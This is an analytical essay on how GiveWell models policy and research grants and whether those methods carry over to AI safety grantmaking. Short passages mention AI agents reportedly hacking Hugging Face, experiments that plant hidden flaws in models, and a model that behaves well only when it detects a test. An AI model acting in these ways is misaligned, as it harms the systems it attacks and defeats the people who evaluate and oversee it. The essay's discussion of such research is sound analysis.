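Multiplying 0.95 by 9 and 380 gives about 3,250 deaths averted, at $400 each. At 58 units per death, that is 0.145 units per dollar, or roughly 43 times the benchmark. GiveWell estimated 44 times. The agreement is partly luck, because this calculation uses today's moral weights and leaves out GiveWell's adjustments for farm output, medical costs and other side effects.

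It also benefits from hindsight. When GiveWell made the grant, Hassenfeld put the chance of a ban in Nepal at 33 percent, and James Snowden, the researcher who had brought CPSP to GiveWell's attention, put it at 55 percent. With those values for p and the other inputs unchanged, the multiples are about 14 and 24.

In 2021 GiveWell recommended about $7 million more for CPSP. It estimated a 60 percent chance that CPSP would affect policy in Nepal and Sri Lanka, 50 percent in the Indian state of Maharashtra, and 30 percent in China, where CPSP had not yet started work. GiveWell estimated that the whole grant would be about 50 times as cost-effective as its benchmark.

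GiveWell modeled a grant to reduce lead exposure in a similar way. GiveWell's *Pure Earth* covers an $8 million grant from 2021 to the charity of that name, partly to stop traders in South Asia from coloring turmeric with a lead compound. GiveWell assumed that the work would bring progress forward by seven years and lower the average lead level in children's blood by 0.2 to 0.4 micrograms per deciliter. It expected a reduction of one microgram per deciliter throughout childhood to raise lifetime earnings by 0.1 percent, so at the middle of the range, a child would earn 0.03 percent more. Nobody could detect a gain that small in any one child, and the grant looks worthwhile only because it might reach so many. GiveWell didn't model the benefits of the activities that took up 55 percent of the money, either because the benefits were too diffuse or because Pure Earth had not yet chosen the countries.

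### Paying to find out

Research is valuable to a funder if it changes what the funder does next. Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, puts GiveWell's spending on research and evaluation at 10 to 20 percent of its funding, including about $10 million a year for new randomized trials. He also sets out the calculation behind such grants, using a $2 million study:

value per dollar = p × A × T × (V − W) ÷ C

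In this case p is the chance that the results lead GiveWell to fund the program, A is the yearly funding that would follow, and T is the number of years that funding would last. V and W are again the multiples for the program and for the alternative.

In Brown's example, a study has a 30 percent chance of a positive result, which would move $10 million a year for ten years from programs at 10 times the benchmark to one at 11 times. Without discounting, the study is worth 0.3 × 10 × 10 × 1 ÷ 2, or 15 times the benchmark. Brown gets 12 because he discounts later years. The difference implies a discount rate of about 4 percent a year, which makes ten years of funding worth about 8.1 years of funding today.

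The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Chance of a positive result is 15%, not 30% | 6 |
| The new funding lasts 5 years, not 10 | 7 |
| The program turns out to be worth 13, not 11 | 37 |

A gain of 1 is smaller than the differences GiveWell trusts its models to detect, but the study only has to be right on average. A small improvement is worth more when GiveWell expects to direct more money, so Coefficient Giving's commitments strengthen the case for research as well as for new programs.

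### Which inputs are measurements

All three models combine some data with guesses about the future.

| Model | Inputs with data behind them | Inputs that are mainly judgment |
|---|---|---|
| New program | Cost of the grant; the program's effect, once someone has tested it | Chance of success; how large the program will grow |
| Policy | Deaths or exposure; effect of similar policies; cost | Chance that a government acts; years sooner; credit due to the grantee |
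| Research | Cost of the study; value of the alternative | Chance that the results change spending; size and duration of the gain |

Some of the data on pesticide suicide are poor. Estimates range from 110,000 to 168,000 deaths a year, and researchers found no figures for countries with about 30 percent of the world's population. The evidence that banning pesticides reduces suicide comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons. In Sri Lanka, for instance, the suicide rate halved between 1995 and 2005, after the country banned several pesticides, but other changes may have contributed.

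Someone could still improve those figures by collecting more data, but the nine years are a judgment. GiveWell used ten years as a reasonable default for policy changes in general, then subtracted one because there was already some global momentum toward regulation. For lead, it started from the same ten and subtracted three. If CPSP brought Nepal's ban forward by only three years, the 2017 grant was worth about 14 times the benchmark instead of 43, and no survey of pesticide deaths would reveal the mistake.

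Another uncertain input is a ban's effect on farm revenue. GiveWell calculated that a 1 percent fall in Indian farm revenue would cancel out the benefit of a 60 percent cut in pesticide suicides. Studies in Sri Lanka and South Korea found no visible drop in harvests after bans, but they couldn't rule out a drop of 1 percent. GiveWell thought a meaningful loss was unlikely, partly because farmers can switch to other products, and lowered its estimate by 30 percent.

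### How the grants turned out

GiveWell's best-documented success is New Incentives. GiveWell paid $4 million for a randomized trial covering 167 clinics, which found that the program raised the share of infants who got particular vaccines by 14 to 21 percentage points. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times what GiveWell had guessed. More than $100 million in grants followed. For each point by which the program's multiple of the benchmark exceeds that of GiveWell's alternative, moving $100 million to the program adds 25 times as much value as spending the trial's $4 million at the benchmark.

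No Lean Season, an Evidence Action program that encouraged poor people to travel for seasonal work, was less successful. Earlier trials had found that it raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a larger trial, which found no effect on migration in 2017 and a 12-point increase in 2018. The program's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below the funding bar. Brown says GiveWell would otherwise probably have directed $5 million a year to the program. The grant failed as an investment in the program, but the trial was well worth funding. To use invented multiples, if it moved $5 million from a program at 5 times the benchmark to one at 10 times, the gain in a single year was equivalent to spending $25 million at the benchmark, or 100 times GiveWell's contribution.

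GiveWell credits CPSP for Nepal's pesticide ban. India banned some pesticides too, but GiveWell thinks it would probably have done so without CPSP. When GiveWell renewed its support, nobody had yet measured whether suicides in Nepal had fallen, so the estimate of 380 lives saved a year was still a prediction. Preventing that many deaths would cut pesticide suicides in Nepal by about 30 percent, yet in 2017 Snowden saw only a 40 percent chance that a ban would cut them by more than 10 percent. He made that forecast before CPSP had collected data on which products mattered most, and it covered weaker bans than the one Nepal adopted, which may explain the difference.

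Since 2019, GiveWell has recommended about $120 million in technical assistance grants, which pay an organization to help a government run a health program. In 2025 GiveWell reviewed five of these programs, which had received about $45 million, and concluded that it would make the grants again. Coverage rose in all the programs for which it had data. In Liberia, for example, the share of pregnant women tested for syphilis at clinics rose from 11 to 88 percent, according to Evidence Action.

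GiveWell was highly uncertain about this conclusion. It mostly lacked reliable estimates of what coverage would have been without the grants. For iron supplements in Indian schools, Evidence Action's surveys showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed 17. If coverage would have risen by 10 points anyway, the program raised it by 24 points according to the surveys and 7 according to the government data. A twofold difference in measured coverage gains then becomes a more than threefold difference in estimated impact. Officials praised the programs, but the grantee was sometimes present when they did.

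The Liberian program met its main target but still lost its funding. It received $3.9 million in 2020 and later needed an unplanned $1.2 million because of inflation, pandemic delays and a longer handover to the government. GiveWell's *Evidence Action* page on the second payment calls it an exit grant, because the overruns had probably made the program too expensive for the good it did. A similar program in Zambia has gone better than planned. GiveWell's *Evidence Action* page on a 2025 top-up there reports that 3.9 percent of the women had active syphilis, compared with an expected 3.0 percent, so each test does more good.

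### Scoring the forecasts

GiveWell's staff write down probabilities when they make a grant. They made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) compared the 198 that had been resolved with what happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time, and GiveWell's staff came fairly close to this standard. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted (25 percent of the time where the average forecast was 17 percent), and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. They were also too optimistic about how soon things would happen.

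Coefficient Giving has scored 743 of its own forecasts and reports a Brier score of 0.217. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Coefficient Giving's score is modestly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 percent. It was overconfident when it gave probabilities of 90 percent or more.

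By the same measure, Snowden, who was keener on the CPSP grant, did better than Hassenfeld. Across their three forecasts about bans in Nepal, India and an Indian state, Snowden scored 0.11 and Hassenfeld 0.16, though three forecasts are weak evidence.

Good calibration on these questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them are about what GiveWell will do, such as whether it will renew a grant, and its staff partly control the answer. Both men thought a second CPSP grant by mid-2019 was about two-thirds likely. There was no second grant by then because CPSP had spent less than expected. Few forecasts are about how many deaths a grant averted or how many years sooner a law passed, because nobody will ever observe the answer.

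In January 2022, GiveWell estimated a 60 percent chance that by April 2023 it would still rate the chlorine dispensers at 6 to 8 times the benchmark or higher. It postponed the new estimate because it lacked data, so it could not score the forecast on time. Later surveys found less than half the expected number of users in Malawi and Uganda.

### Whether the bets are worth making

GiveWell accepts that it is often less sure of individual grants outside the Top Charities, but it believes that together these grants are the best use of an extra dollar. A few large successes can make up for many failures. If GiveWell had made five policy grants the size of CPSP's first one, and only one had matched the result in Nepal while the rest achieved nothing, their average cost-effectiveness would be about 9 times the benchmark, near the top of the range for its best charities in 2018. Failures can also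 be useful if they stop GiveWell from spending more on a program, as happened with No Lean Season.

The argument depends on GiveWell recognizing which grants succeeded, which is where its checks are weakest. If a funder credits itself with nine years of a policy in Nepal, that one success can offset many failures. High estimates with little evidence behind them are also the most likely to be high by chance. GiveWell acknowledges that its estimates usually fall as it learns more. It replies that its estimate for CPSP, 50 times the benchmark, could be five times too high and still match a good Top Charity grant. That is a reasonable answer if one input is wrong, but it is less reassuring when several inputs are guesses, because their errors multiply.

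Personal relationships matter more when a grant depends so much on judgment. Neil Buddy Shah left his post as GiveWell's managing director to run CHAI in 2022, and GiveWell recommended the incubator grant a few months later, after consulting him. GiveWell disclosed this, but outsiders can't check a judgment about an organization's promise the way they can check a trial.

GiveWell doesn't treat these estimates as equivalent to those for its Top Charities. It says the CPSP figures contain less information, and that it built the Pure Earth model mainly to organize its thinking and compare parts of the proposal. Two staff members estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance that Pure Earth's direct work would turn out to be less than 5 times as cost-effective as cash, and a 15 to 20 percent chance that it would exceed 20 times.

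After reviewing technical assistance, GiveWell decided to build simpler models for such grants. It had built a very detailed model for in-line chlorination in India, based on a few specific scenarios, and now thinks it should have spent less time on that model. Programs that work through governments kept changing in ways the models had not included. In Tanzania, for example, an organization that GiveWell funded to improve the supply of a pneumonia drug also helped the health ministry forecast its need for bed nets and HIV medicine.

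GiveWell plans to pay for more independent surveys and to collect data before programs start. It also plans to rely more on the grantee's track record, its relationship with the government, and conversations with officials. This is easier with an established organization such as Evidence Action than with a new one. CPSP had no record as an organization in 2017, although its director had helped bring about pesticide bans in Sri Lanka. Pure Earth had worked on lead for years, but mostly on pollution from battery recycling, which the grant did not cover.

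## Which steps need a track record, and what AI safety grants lack

When GiveWell first funded CPSP, the organization had no track record. But researchers had already estimated how many people die from pesticides each year and had studied suicide rates in Sri Lanka before and after its pesticide bans. A grantmaker can use a track record for the problem, the intervention or the organization, and if one is missing, can rely on the others. GiveWell says it bases its estimates on the actual costs and results of past projects as far as possible. A grant meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI has no such results to draw on, because the catastrophe has not happened and nobody has measured what would prevent it.

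### What each step needs

| Step in GiveWell's model | Record it needs | What is left without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person reached | The organization's spending and deliveries | Costs of similar programs |
| Harm expected without the program | The problem | A forecast |
| Share of that harm prevented | The intervention | A guess |
| Discount for overstated results | The intervention (a measured effect) | Nothing to discount |
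| Correction for new places and years | The intervention, and conditions in both settings | Nothing to carry over |
| Plausibility cap | The problem, and a related measured effect | Intuition about what is too large |
| Moral weights | None | The same weights |
| Risks particular to the charity | The organization | Opinions of its managers |
| Reaction of other funders | None, though their past decisions help | Much the same judgment |
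| Benchmark and funding bar | None | The same bar |
| Monitoring and lookbacks | The organization, and the problem after the grant | A check on delivery only |

Moral weights come from surveys and value judgments, so GiveWell could use the same weight for a death from any cause. Its weights do not cover some losses that people fear from AI, however, such as generations who are never born. The deduction for other funders is already mostly judgment in global health, and it may be easier to estimate in AI safety because there are few funders to ask. According to rough figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving provided more than 70 percent of the listed funders' giving in 2025. The serious gaps are in the steps that estimate the harm and the share of it that a program prevents.

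### Why a discount needs a measurement

A discount multiplies an observed effect, so it can't be applied where no effect has been observed. Staff can guess the effect, but the guess then determines the result, and halving it only produces another guess. The weighted-average method that SoGive used for deworming has the same limitation, because a missing measurement gets no weight and the combined estimate is just the starting belief.

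In some cases, AI safety differs from global health only in degree. GiveWell's estimate for deworming, for example, also depends mostly on what staff believed beforehand. But staff could base that belief on deworming's measured effects on schooling, and replications in other fields show roughly how far published effects are overstated. No comparable set of results shows how far people overestimate the effect of AI safety work. AI safety grants therefore lack GiveWell's main protection against exaggerated effects, though this doesn't mean that they do little good.

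GiveWell has a procedure for inputs with no data, such as how many years sooner a law will pass. It starts from a timeframe that seems reasonable, then adjusts it in small steps after talking to experts and looking at cases in other countries. GiveWell is unsure how a separate correction at the end of a model could apply to such inputs, since they already represent what staff believe.

### A $1 million grant to test AI models

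Suppose a team asks for $1 million to test new AI models for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the people who oversee them, and report problems to the developer before release. The aim is to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. The guesses below are invented.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe without the grant | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
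| Share of that risk from behavior that tests could reveal in time | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Chance that this team's tests reveal it | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Chance that the developer then fixes it or withholds the model | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Chance that nobody else would have found it or paid for the work | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Moral weight of one death | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| Cost | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |

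Multiplying the low guesses gives 0.025 expected deaths averted, or one for every $40 million, while multiplying the high guesses gives 125,000, or one for every $8. With the moral weights included, and one unit of value costing $300 at the benchmark, the grant is worth between 0.00045 and 4,500 times the benchmark. The high result is ten million times the low one. For GiveWell's net campaign in Uganda, the same exercise gave about 2 and 77, a difference of less than 40 times.

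As in Uganda, the two extremes overstate the uncertainty. If each pair marks the middle half of an input's range and the inputs are independent, the earlier formula for combining ranges puts the middle half of the result's range at about 0.03 to 60 times the benchmark. The top of that range is still about 1,800 times the bottom, and GiveWell's funding bar of 6 times the benchmark is well inside it.

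The chance of the catastrophe and the chance that this team's tests reveal the danger together cause three-quarters of this spread, in equal parts. The moral weight contributes less than 1 percent. In Uganda, the burden was also the largest source of uncertainty, but the high estimate of the malaria death rate was three times the low one, compared with a hundred times here.

A discount would not narrow the range. If GiveWell applied the 0.13 that it uses for deworming, the two extremes would fall to about 0.00006 and 585, still seven powers of ten apart. The average would not be a reliable estimate either, because it depends mostly on the highest guesses, which are the hardest to check. The table also leaves out possible harm. A team that finds nothing might reassure a developer who should have been worried, and the grant's value would then be negative.

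*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) has a similar problem. It presents an attempt at this kind of estimate that Sempere made some years earlier for SoGive. Sempere calls randomized trials impossible for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), because nobody can run several copies of the world and treat them differently. Sempere instead estimates what the whole field of AI safety has achieved and divides by what it has cost.

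| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the field so far | 0.01% to 2% |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 to $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years |

The resulting cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, a factor of about 700. By the same formula as before, the first input accounts for about two-thirds of that spread. Salaries and careers, which an analyst could look up, account for only about 3 percent.

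If an existential catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 800,000 expected deaths, at between $2 and $1,600 each. Even the high end is well below the cost of GiveWell's Congolese malaria net grant, about $4,100 per death averted. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on Sempere's first input, which assumes that the field has lowered the risk by at least 0.01 percent. Sempere concedes that the field's value may have been negative, for example because its warnings drew attention to how powerful AI could become and so encouraged people to build it. SoGive suspected that the field had removed more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people.

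### Harms that someone can count

Some harms from AI have already happened. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Investigators can establish when such an event happened, whom it harmed, what it cost and what went wrong. If somebody keeps a list, an analyst can count these events each year. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work gives an incident-tracking database as an example of a project it might fund.

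For harms of this kind, GiveWell's method needs little change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that banks in one country record $200 million a year in losses to scams that use cloned voices, and that a $1 million grant for detection software would cut those losses by 1 to 5 percent. The grant would save $2 million to $10 million a year. The high estimate is five times the low one, and a trial in which some banks get the software first could narrow the gap. Using the trial's results, GiveWell might still find that the program does badly against the benchmark, because it counts a dollar lost by a well-off bank customer for far less than a dollar gained by someone living on $2.15 a day.

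Analysts have very little data for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Ten years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because an event with that chance has a 5 percent probability of never occurring in ten years. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is a poor assumption when developers keep releasing more capable models.

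Counts of smaller incidents aren't enough to estimate how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe. GiveWell assumes that malaria deaths fall in proportion to malaria cases, but it knows roughly how often malaria kills. Nobody knows how many hacks by AI agents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether preventing the hacks would make a catastrophe less likely.

### What GiveWell's policy grants have in common with AI safety grants

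GiveWell has never required a measured effect for every grant. It credited CPSP with bringing Nepal's pesticide ban forward by nine years, an estimate that didn't come from a trial. Someone who accepts such a grant can't object to an AI safety grant merely because staff had to guess some of the inputs.

Coefficient Giving has gone further in its health work. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* page describes a $350,000 grant to a team developing a cheap, portable scanner for lead in paint. For the scanner to do much good, regulators had to validate its accuracy, national authorities had to use it where lead paint is a serious danger, and its use had to reduce the lead in paint on the market. Staff multiplied their probability estimates for these steps and expected the project to remove 0.16 percent of the world's lead burden, worth about 23,000 years of healthy life.

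Coefficient Giving measures value in units equal to the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. It estimates that the scanner produces about 6,500 units per dollar, above the minimum of around 2,000. The scanner would fall below that minimum if the estimate were more than about 3.3 times too high. The chain of guesses is much like the one for the invented AI grant, except that it starts from an estimate of the harm lead is already doing. If the burden alone had a hundredfold range, as in the AI example, the calculation could not have shown whether the project met the minimum.

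The results of health policy grants are also easier to check than those of AI safety grants. Officials in Nepal can count deaths from the banned pesticides and see whether they have fallen. If a government passes a law requiring tests of AI models and no catastrophe follows, the law may have worked, or there may have been no catastrophe to prevent. GiveWell's health policy grants are therefore a precedent for accepting guesses about politics, but not for also guessing the size of the problem and the effect of the remedy.

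### Testing safety methods on the models that exist

Researchers can measure whether a safety method works on today's AI models, and in some ways these experiments are better than trials in global health. A researcher can run the same model thousands of times with and without a safeguard, without participants dropping out or anybody having to go without treatment.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued a *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. It gives several examples of research that measures an effect. In some experiments, one team builds a system meant to follow safety rules reliably, and another searches for inputs that make it break them. In others, researchers deliberately train a hidden flaw into a model and check whether standard methods can find or remove it. An evaluator could discount the measured effects for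 small samples or selective publication, as GiveWell does with trial results.

The result is hard to apply to future models. The same document warns that many current techniques "seem likely to break down" as AI becomes more capable, because most depend on the model being unable to outsmart the people checking it. For example, a model that could reliably tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test. A safeguard that stops 90 percent of attempts today might stop nearly all of them or none in a future model, and no one yet has the data to tell which.

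GiveWell faces a milder version of this problem with insecticide resistance, because researchers can catch resistant mosquitoes and test them, while they can't test AI models that haven't been built.

Measurements on current models would still narrow the estimate for the $1 million grant. After a few years of results, a funder could see how often the team finds problems that developers missed, and how often the developers fix them. If that narrowed the range for the team's chance of success from hundredfold to tenfold, and the range for the developer's response from tenfold to twofold, the highest estimate would be about 200,000 times the lowest, instead of 10 million times. The funder could then choose more easily between two testing teams, since both face the same unknown risk of catastrophe, but still couldn't tell whether either team is a better use of money than nets.

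### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, described a different way of choosing grants at Open Philanthropy, which he called hits-based giving. The funder is willing to make grants that are more than 90 percent likely to fail. It accepts that most of its grants will fail and expects a few enormous successes to make up for them. Karnofsky compares two imaginary grants of $1 million, one that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and another that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considers them equally good.

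Karnofsky gives the examples of the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for farming research widely credited with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Neither had strong evidence in advance that the work would succeed. He argues that a funder who insisted on such evidence would mostly back ideas that others had already explored and funded. Instead, he wants staff to know a field deeply, to ask how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it would do if it were misguided, and to consider how many others are already working on the problem.

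This is a good answer to the complaint that an AI safety grant will probably achieve nothing, because a large enough success can justify a low chance of achieving it. But Karnofsky specifies a 10 percent chance in his example. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, the second grant would prevent between 5 and 500 deaths on average, and it would no longer be clear which grant would prevent more deaths.

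A hits-based funder also has to recognize its hits. Farmers could see their harvests grow, and women could see that the pill worked. Karnofsky admits that focusing on famous successes may hide many failures, though he thinks this matters less because he drew the successes from a short list of prominent philanthropists. Counting the hits could test this, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offers $1,500 for carrying out such a study. Counting would be much harder for grants to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a grant that succeeds completely and one that fails completely can both be followed by no catastrophe.

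Karnofsky had earlier argued the other side. In a 2011 post on GiveWell's blog, he opposed taking expected-value estimates literally and preferred strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more, according to a comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. The two positions are compatible if a hits-based funder's staff can tell which long shots are promising. But hits-based giving then depends on their judgment, and in AI safety they get little feedback on how good that judgment is.

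### How AI safety funders choose

The funders' own accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe judging people and plans. Coefficient Giving assessed applications to its AI governance program, which closed in January 2026, "holistically". At the first stage, it gave the most weight to whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, whether the applicants had managed similar work well or showed promise, and whether they made sound decisions under uncertainty. Later it also considered the project's risks, budget and scale.

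Cost-effectiveness was on the list, but there it meant whether the budget was reasonable for the planned activities, including the time the project would take from other people. That is a much narrower question than how much good each dollar does. Coefficient Giving's cost-effectiveness page is mainly about global health, where the organization says its methods are most developed. Coefficient Giving also says staff may skip a full analysis for grants that are very small or hard to model.

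Coefficient Giving asks for only one of the three kinds of record, the organization's. For general support, it wants a history of relevant work, sound finances and projects finished on time. For a first grant, it usually prefers to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then decide on more after seeing how the project is going. This is sensible without an estimate of effect, since it limits the loss on a weak team. The 2025 program for technical research required even less for small grants, which staff expected to decide on from a written plan and a short video call.

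Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million toward an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution had no track record, so the case for the grant must have depended heavily on the people and the plan. Coefficient Giving is hurrying because it thinks AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, in which case a slower and better-checked decision could come too late.

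Other funders also rely largely on judgment. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says in *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method is "a bit different" from GiveWell's. Outsiders can't easily compare the two methods. A commenter in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* points out that large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will have money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism. Grantmakers at Manifund, a smaller platform where grants are public, decide independently.

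EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund for new and small projects. The old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to return little or nothing and "the occasional home run" to make up for the rest. It plans to publish quarterly reports that explain its grants and assess their impact, and it asks donors to judge the fund by those reports.

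Coefficient Giving's AI staff do apply some minimum return. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, one of them explains that a good organization may not get more money because the extra spending would fall below the team's "ROI bar" (return on investment). Neither the post nor the reply gives a figure. The post also says that the team has learned from more than ten years of watching what its grants achieved, partly through private information from grantees. The results it could have observed are whether researchers published useful work, whether companies adopted a test, and whether governments took up a proposal. For example, the team recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had already pioneered research on how AI models might fake good behavior and how to control models that can't be trusted.

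## Substitutes for trials in judging AI safety grants

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, so funders and evaluators count other things, such as researchers trained, forecasts that came true and companies that adopted a tool. These are proxies, like the cases of diarrhea in GiveWell's early estimates for clean water. Medical researchers have relied on proxies for decades and have found that they can be badly misleading.

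### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive. Researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, which changes sooner and which they hope will predict the outcome that matters. In the statistician Ross Prentice's definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. A study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, lists four conditions for checking this:

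1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The last condition requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

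The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how researchers tested whether this saved lives. They took patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed and assigned them to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos. The drugs reduced the surrogate, extra beats, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, and they caused about one additional death for every 21 patients.

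The researchers could discover this only by counting deaths. Three of Prentice's four conditions require data on the true outcome. No such data exist for AI catastrophes, so no proxy for AI safety can pass his test. An evaluator can still ask whether there is good reason to think a proxy changes when the risk does, what the proxy's value would have been without the grant, and whether a grantee could raise that value without doing any good.

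### Researchers trained

The most common proxy is the number of people who work in AI safety after a training program. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS reports that in most cohorts, at least 90 percent of respondents said they worked at an AI safety organization. For the most recent cohort in the survey, the figures are 94 percent at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a frontier lab, so the two categories must overlap heavily. Separating them would help show whether alumni make AI safer or just more capable.

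MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to answer. In an earlier survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS also reports that 10 percent thought the program had sped up publication by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months.

These answers are the alumni's opinions about an alternative they never experienced. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked for better evidence in the public materials of 17 programs.

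| Practice | Programs that do it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Publish any comparison group | 0 |
| Chose outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Publish a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Publish the response rate of their survey | 2 |
| Publish caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters points out that 30 percent of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and that people this motivated might well have entered the field anyway. A placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The MATS survey gives some reason to worry about the second condition. When asked how the program had helped, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, but 30 named a stronger résumé, which may just move one applicant ahead of another, and 21 named a reference from their mentor.

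A Coefficient Giving staff member makes the case for such programs in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In 2023 their team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Sixty percent named a program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were the most common influence, named by 25 percent. This is better evidence than a program's survey of its own alumni, because respondents could have named anything. But the team surveyed people who were already in the field or close to it, so the survey can't show how many others attended the same university groups and did something else. It also can't show how many respondents would have entered the field some other way.

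For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, the consultancy Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants instead of relying on those who answered a survey. It identified participants who did more safety research after the camp and judged whether each would have succeeded without it. Arb tentatively concluded that creating new researchers this way was slightly better than funding a typical project, but warned that this depends heavily on one's views about AI safety.

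Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly tries to get strong people into safety careers sooner, so it picks the strongest applicants. He presumes that these applicants would take a better option, such as a full-time safety job, if they had one. Starting a year sooner may be valuable if little time remains. But a placement rate doesn't measure how much sooner people start, and any program can raise its rate by admitting people who were about to be hired anyway.

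The number of new researchers may also be the wrong measure. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that training programs neglect advocates and people who can run organizations. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and grantmakers to support them.

### Applicants just above and below the line

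Training programs reject most of their applicants, and Thomas-Walters proposes using the rejected ones as a comparison group. If a program scores applicants and admits those above a cutoff, the people just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike. If a larger share of those just above it work in AI safety 18 months later, the difference would then be due to the program. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, needs no randomization, and evaluators could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in lists of publications.

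Researchers have used the method on similar decisions elsewhere. In 2018, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt published a study of Dutch grants for early-career scientists. Winners who scored just above the funding line received more than twice as much research funding in the eight years after the decision as applicants who scored just below it.

The design would be hard to use at MATS. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied, and the roughly 600 with the highest scores advanced to a round in which mentors ranked candidates for about 120 places. Someone just above the score cutoff therefore gained only a small chance of a place. If that chance was 10 percent, and the fellowship raises the probability of a safety career by 30 percentage points, then that probability would be only 3 points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. An evaluator would need around 4,400 people on each side to have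 an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A better comparison would be between the last person each mentor accepted and the first person that mentor turned down. An evaluator would then need only about 45 people in each group to detect a 30-point effect, or about 175 to detect a 15-point effect. A cohort with about 100 mentors might supply up to 100 pairs, minus those in which another mentor accepted the rejected applicant. Smaller programs, with cohorts of 12 to 30, would have to pool their data.

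A commenter who works with ML4Good, another training program, objected that the program runs mostly for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A comparison at the margin would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that these people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, and the comparison would show only whether to admit a few more people, not whether to run the program at all.

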